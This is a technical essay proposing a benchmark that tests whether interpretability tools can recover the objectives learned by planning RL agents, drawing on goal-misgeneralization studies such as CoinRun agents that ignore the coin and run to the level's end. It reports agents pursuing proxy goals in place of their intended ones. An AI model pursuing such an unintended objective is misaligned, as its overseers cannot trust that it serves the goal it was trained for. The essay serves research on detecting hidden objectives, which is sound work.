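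Saliency maps show what changes a prediction, but the change may be harmless shaping. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to remove this distraction before anyone looks at the reward. They search for the potential $\Phi$ that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible:

$$\min_\Phi\; \mathbb E\,\big[\,f\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)\,\big].$$

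If $f$ is the absolute value, the search favors rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another version favors rewards that change little from one step to the next. Jenner and Gleave added several kinds of shaping, including random numbers, to a single goal reward on a 10×10 grid, and the search recovered something close to the original reward each time.

The method worked less well on learned rewards. Grid rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy afterward, and those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. In Mountain Car, the learned rewards became clearly simpler but kept some noise. Since shaping alone couldn't remove this noise, it was probably real error. The method should therefore help most with latent reward maps, where training doesn't determine the shaping, and less with reward heads, whose labels already rule out most shaping.

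Other researchers have built reward models that are readable from the start, such as decision trees or logical rules. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that this can reduce performance, and instead explains a trained reward model using alternative courses of action. An agent with a built-in planner already generates such alternatives when it plans, and predicts a reward for each step. A tester could compare the chosen plan with one that scored almost as high, find the step where their predicted rewards diverge, and check in the simulator whether the environment's rewards diverge there too.

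## Testing objective-detection tools on these agents

If testers know what reward a planner has learned and have shown that it drives the planner's actions, they can test whether a tool can recover that reward without access to the answer. A set of agents prepared this way is a known-objective benchmark. At least some of the agents should have learned a reward that differs from the environment's, or a tool could get a perfect score by always reporting the environment's reward.

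A short search found no published study that runs this whole comparison, so the protocol described here is a proposal. Several groups have run parts of it, but on agents without built-in planners.

### From training levels to a score

The benchmark has six steps:

1. Choose two rules that earn the same reward in every training level, such as "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level." Build test levels where the rules earn different rewards.
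2. Train a number of agents, query each one's learned reward in the test levels, and record the answers as the key.
3. Edit the learned reward and check that the agent's actions follow the edit. If they don't, use the agent only as a control.
4. Remove the labels that show what each part of the network does.
5. Give the agent to the tool and ask for its objective.
6. Compare the tool's report with the key.

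Some levels look like good tests but aren't. Suppose a coin lies on the only route to the end of a level, and collecting it doesn't stop the game. An agent heading for the end picks up the coin anyway, so its behavior doesn't reveal which rule it learned. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the problem exactly. Let $R$ be the true goal, $\tilde R$ a proxy goal, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under $R$. The level doesn't distinguish the two goals if

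$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level is useful for testing if pursuing the proxy can cost the agent a good deal of true return.

How testers remove the labels depends on the agent. In a value iteration network or TreeQN, the planner consists of network operations, so testers can give the tool a single computation from image to action. They can shuffle the units within each layer without changing any output, which keeps the key valid. In MuZero and PlaNet, ordinary program code runs the search and calls the networks many times per move. A tool given this code could immediately find the reward head, because the code adds up its outputs. These agents are better suited to the harder version of the test, where one network has to reproduce the whole planner.

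Testers also have to decide which levels the tool can run the agent on. If these include the test levels, the tool may be able to identify the agent's objective just from where the agent goes. The main test should therefore provide only the weights, the activations and the training levels. A second test can add the test levels to measure how much they help.

### Worked example: a coin at the end of the level

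Take a level that is a row of nine cells, with a coin worth 10. In training the coin is always in the last cell, so the reward head gets labels for only two of the four possible combinations:

| | In the last cell | In any other cell |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches a coin | 10 | No label |
| Agent reaches no coin | No label | 0 |

To fill the gaps, a tester places a coin away from the last cell, moves the agent to the coin and then to the empty last cell, and queries the head each time. If the head learned "coin," it predicts 10 and then 0. If it learned "last cell," it predicts 0 and then 10. If it learned to require both, it predicts 0 twice, and if it learned to accept either, it predicts 10 twice. The key should therefore record the predicted numbers instead of labeling every agent "coin" or "last cell."

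Suppose one agent's head predicts 1 for the misplaced coin and 9 for the empty last cell. The agent starts in cell 6, with the coin three moves to its left in cell 3 and the last cell three moves to its right. If its planner looks three moves ahead and uses no value function, the agent goes right, because the two rewards are equally far away and the one on the right is larger. The tester then swaps the two predictions, and the agent should go left. If it does, the key for the agent with its original predictions is "mostly the last cell, and slightly the coin."

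An agent whose reward head requires both features would predict no reward anywhere in this level and might wander about. It would seem to an observer to have lost its competence, although its planner works and the problem is in its learned reward. The test set also needs levels without a coin. Michaud and colleagues' reward network had learned to predict reward whenever no goal was visible, and only screens without a goal revealed this.

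To score a tool, testers need some agents that learned "coin" and some that learned "last cell." With ten of each, a tool that guesses at random gets 15 or more of the 20 right about 2% of the time, so 15 correct answers would be fairly good evidence that a tool works. If 19 of the 20 had learned "last cell," a tool could score 95% by always answering "last cell."

Testers should also use the tool's report to predict what the agent will do in new levels, because even a nearly correct report can lead to wrong predictions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy reward function gives a small reward for a state that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long stretch without reward, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate state and never goes for the goal. If a tool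 identified the goal but missed the small reward, testers would wrongly expect the agent to go for the goal.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a platform game with enemies and obstacles. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training was always beside the wall at the right end of the level. When the coin was placed randomly in test levels, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

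It still collected the coin a little more often than a policy that couldn't see the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar advantage of 3.63% for an agent trained on 100,000 levels, and suggests that the agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. If so, the advantage is not evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found other kinds of proxy in mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it generalized by color instead of shape. In another maze, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had the reverse. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys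 were useless.

The experiment most relevant to a benchmark compares the actor and the critic in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The critic assigned much higher values to images from the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. They then changed the end wall so that the actor could pass through it. If the actor had sought the states that the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

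The result for the actor is very clear, but it's less clear that the critic had a goal of its own. A critic estimates future reward, which in training did come just beside the wall. The agent had never been past a wall then, so the low values there may only reflect unfamiliar images. The agents were also trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard model-free method that updates the actor largely based on the rewards the agent collects, with the critic as a baseline. Training therefore didn't strongly push the actor toward the places where the critic's values were highest. Still, two parts of one agent implied different goals, so a benchmark has to specify which part a tool should report on. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate or address mesa-optimization.

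An agent may also ignore the coin because its network doesn't represent it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two helpers that decided at each step whether a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. One helper received the screen image and called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the screen and called the expert on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where the coin often lay.

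Trinh and colleagues think this suggests that the agent's representation leaves out the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the helper may have failed to use information that was there. But if they are right, a tool that reported "prefers the end of the level to the coin" would describe a comparison the network can't make. The same could happen in MuZero, because it doesn't have to reconstruct the screen. It is less likely in Dreamer, which has to reconstruct the screen, though a decoder can miss an object as small as a coin.

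### How training determines which rule an agent learns

A benchmark needs agents that learned each rule, and testers can influence which rule an agent learns by changing the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun failure became much rarer when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level.

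Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of the mixture more finely, in three grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. The cheese is usually in a corner in the first world and on a dish in the second, and in the third the mouse opens chests with keys. The share $\alpha$ of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the researchers tested the agents only on such levels.

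With ordinary training on random levels, the agents pursued the proxy until $\alpha$ reached about 10% in the corner and chest worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. Rare levels may not be enough because they have little effect on average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 1%, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can therefore end with either that policy or one that pursues the intended goal. Which one it finds depends on what the network learns most easily, which this bound doesn't cover.

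They compared this with training methods in which an adversary picks levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of place, so the adversary selects those levels more often. The most flexible adversary, given exact regret, produced agents that pursued the true goal in all three worlds, even at $\alpha$ = 1 in 100,000. With estimated regret, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the chest world.

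Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted to prevent misgeneralization, but a tester could use both methods to make matched pairs of agents. The agents in each pair would have the same architecture and train on nearly the same levels, yet one would pursue the cheese and the other the corner. A tool that told them apart couldn't be relying on differences in architecture.

Training history also has an effect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as a logistic function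 of the difference in scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The choices were this consistent even though training had never rewarded choosing between two goals.

Goals from the first stage often persisted through the second. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a learned weight. In the simplest version, an object's value is the sum of its features' weights, and training on a goal raises that sum to a fixed level:

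$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{v^* - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi.$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $\phi$ marks the goal's features with ones, and $v^*$ is the level. (The full model adds a matrix that lets some features count for more and lets training on one feature affect another.)

Say $v^* = 2$ and all weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 1 each. Training then moves to a red diamond, which already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training splits the missing 1 equally between its features, so red rises to 1.5 and diamond to 0.5. The red cross now has a value of 2.5 and the red diamond has a value of 2. The model predicts that the agent will choose its old goal over its current one about 62% of the time.

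Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 parameters to an enlarged set of 298 agents, including some trained with distractor objects. It predicted the agents' preferences better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the training stages predicted them almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which goals the agent trained on. They trained each agent with a single random seed and used only one kind of network.

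Their model predicts an agent's preferences from the training record alone. This makes it a useful baseline for the benchmark, because a tool that inspects the network's weights should do better.

### What is missing for agents that plan

Langosco, Trinh, Abdel Sadek, Brown and their colleagues all used PPO. Their agents have no reward head, so nobody can check a tool's output against a recorded inner reward. A short search found no goal misgeneralization study on MuZero or Dreamer. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related failure in agents that generate target states while planning. Most of these agents treated unreachable targets as reachable. They mispredicted what was possible, but an observer could easily mistake this for a strange goal.

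*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes what misgeneralization might look like in a planner. If the learned reward model is biased, improving the transition model can make the agent's behavior worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal. Testers could try this thought experiment on the coin agents. An agent that values the empty last cell and misjudges its jumps may fall into a pit on the way, but with the true dynamics it would run safely past the coin to the end.

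### Controls

A tool could produce the right answer for the wrong reason, such as by inferring the objective from the training levels or reporting the most prominent feature in the network. The controls test for this by changing the correct answer while keeping most of the agent the same.

| Agent given to the tool | Correct report | Likely explanation for a wrong report |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet with a replaced reward head | The new reward | The tool relies on the training levels or on features of the world model |
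| PlaNet with an extra, unused head that predicts something else | The original reward | The tool reports any quantity it can decode |
| MuZero's policy prior, with the search switched off | No reward prediction in use | The tool infers an objective from behavior |
| DreamerV3's actor, with the reward head still in the file | No reward prediction in use | The tool finds the reward head without checking whether it affects actions |

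PlaNet is the best choice for the test that replaces the reward head, because it has no value function or policy network left over from the old task. The new head should be as accurate and smooth as the original, or the tool might detect the replacement itself rather than the change in objective.

The Dreamer control relies on a distinction in Zhao's glossary between decision-time planning, which concerns the action an agent is about to take, and background planning, which doesn't immediately improve the next decision. Dreamer does only background planning. Testers could make two agents from one trained Dreamer by letting its actor choose the actions in one and a PlaNet-style search choose them in the other. The agents would have the same world model and reward head, and might behave almost identically, but only the one with the search would use predicted rewards when it acts.

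The actor arguably still has an objective, since training selected it for high predicted reward. "No reward prediction in use" is the correct result only for a tool designed to find the objective inside a search. For a tool designed to find goals of any kind, "the end of the level" may be a reasonable result. The tool's designers should state before the test which of these it is meant to find.

### Distilling a planner into one network

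Even without labels, a planner made of separate networks is much tidier than an ordinary trained network. For a harder test, testers could distill the planner by training a single student network to copy its moves. MuZero already does something similar when it trains its prior policy to imitate the search.

The teacher's objective is a valid answer key only if the student learns the same objective. In the training levels, a planner that seeks the coin makes the same moves as one that seeks the last cell, so a student that copies only those moves could learn either rule, as the original agent could have. Testers should therefore have the student copy moves in levels where the two rules lead to different moves, then check it in further levels of that kind.

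A student that passes this check may still not plan. It could have learned a set of reactions, such as "if the coin is on the left, go left," without representing any reward. The planner's key would then describe what the student's behavior achieves but nothing inside the student. A recurrent student is more likely to keep a search because, like the Sokoban network, it can do several rounds of computation before each move. Testers would need separate evidence that it searches, for example by checking whether extra rounds improve its play in difficult levels.

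A more gradual approach would start from a value iteration network or TreeQN. Testers could place its parts inside one large network, adding connections of weight 0 between units that were previously separate. The large network would compute exactly what the original did. Further training would change those weights and mix the parts together. Testers could edit the reward at intervals and check the agent's behavior to see how long the original key remains valid. They could also note when the tool stops finding the objective.

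### What a policy alone reveals

If a student network is too tangled to inspect, testers may have only its choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such choices can reveal a lot about what a policy encodes. They consider an agent that takes a goal as input, where a goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. The agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If the agent can see the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules, anyone can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from its policy, with an error of at most

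$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for a transition of probability $P$. Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices together pin down the probabilities. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an optimal agent that handles sequences of 51 sub-goals reveals it to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one reveals it equally well if it can handle 101.

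In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. Richens and colleagues still recovered the transitions with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. They also prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes contains no information about the transitions.

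This recovers the agent's world model, and the tester has to know the agent's goals to do it. Richens and colleagues compare it with two familiar problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model. Their result finds the world model from a policy and a goal. A benchmark tester usually has a simulator and wants the goal, which makes inverse reinforcement learning the relevant problem. Richens and colleagues note that, in that problem, even an optimal policy fully determines the reward only if one can observe that policy in several environments.

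Their theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. A student that reacts without planning could pass the same test as one that searches. Testers would have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

### Objections to hand-built planners

Programmers wrote the search in these agents, so testers would need other networks, such as the Sokoban player, to check whether a tool can detect a search. The programmers' choice of search also determines what form the objective takes. PlaNet's planner adds up a reward for each step, while the Sokoban network extends routes from both ends without summing rewards. A tool that looks for such sums could do well on PlaNet and find nothing in the Sokoban network. Success on these agents is therefore weak evidence that a tool works on learned searches. Failure is more informative, because a tool that misses the objective of a tidy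 planner will probably miss one in a messier network too, unless it relies on a property of ordinary networks that the planner lacks.

Critics could also object that nothing in ordinary training keeps reward, value and dynamics in separate places, so scores on modular agents may overstate how well the tools would work on ordinarily trained ones. Testers can measure this effect with the merged and distilled versions. If a tool identifies 18 of 20 objectives in the modular agents but only 10 after a little further training has mixed the parts, it was relying on their separation. Those versions still begin with a hand-built planner, though, and might keep traces of its structure that a network trained from scratch wouldn't have.

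The objection about labels is more serious for reward heads. Training fitted the head to the environment's reward, so a tool could find it by looking for whatever predicts that reward best. In the coin example, though, the labels determine only two of the table's four entries, and the tool's score should depend on the other two. A tool that finds the head and assumes it learned "coin" will be wrong about every agent that learned "last cell." Testers can run a stricter test with a value iteration network, whose reward map has no labels. The answer key is then less certain, because a low number on that map may represent a wall rather than something the agent avoids.

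Finally, a tool might detect the interface between two modules instead of the objective. In PlaNet, the reward head passes a single number per step to the planner, and a tool could learn to look for such narrow connections. The unused head in the controls would expose a tool that doesn't check whether the number affects the agent's actions. Dreamer's continue predictor offers a natural version of the same test. It also outputs one number per step, and that number does affect the plan in a PlaNet-style search that uses it. A tool that can't distinguish this output from the reward has detected only an interface. Even a tool that picks the right output still has to identify what makes it rise.
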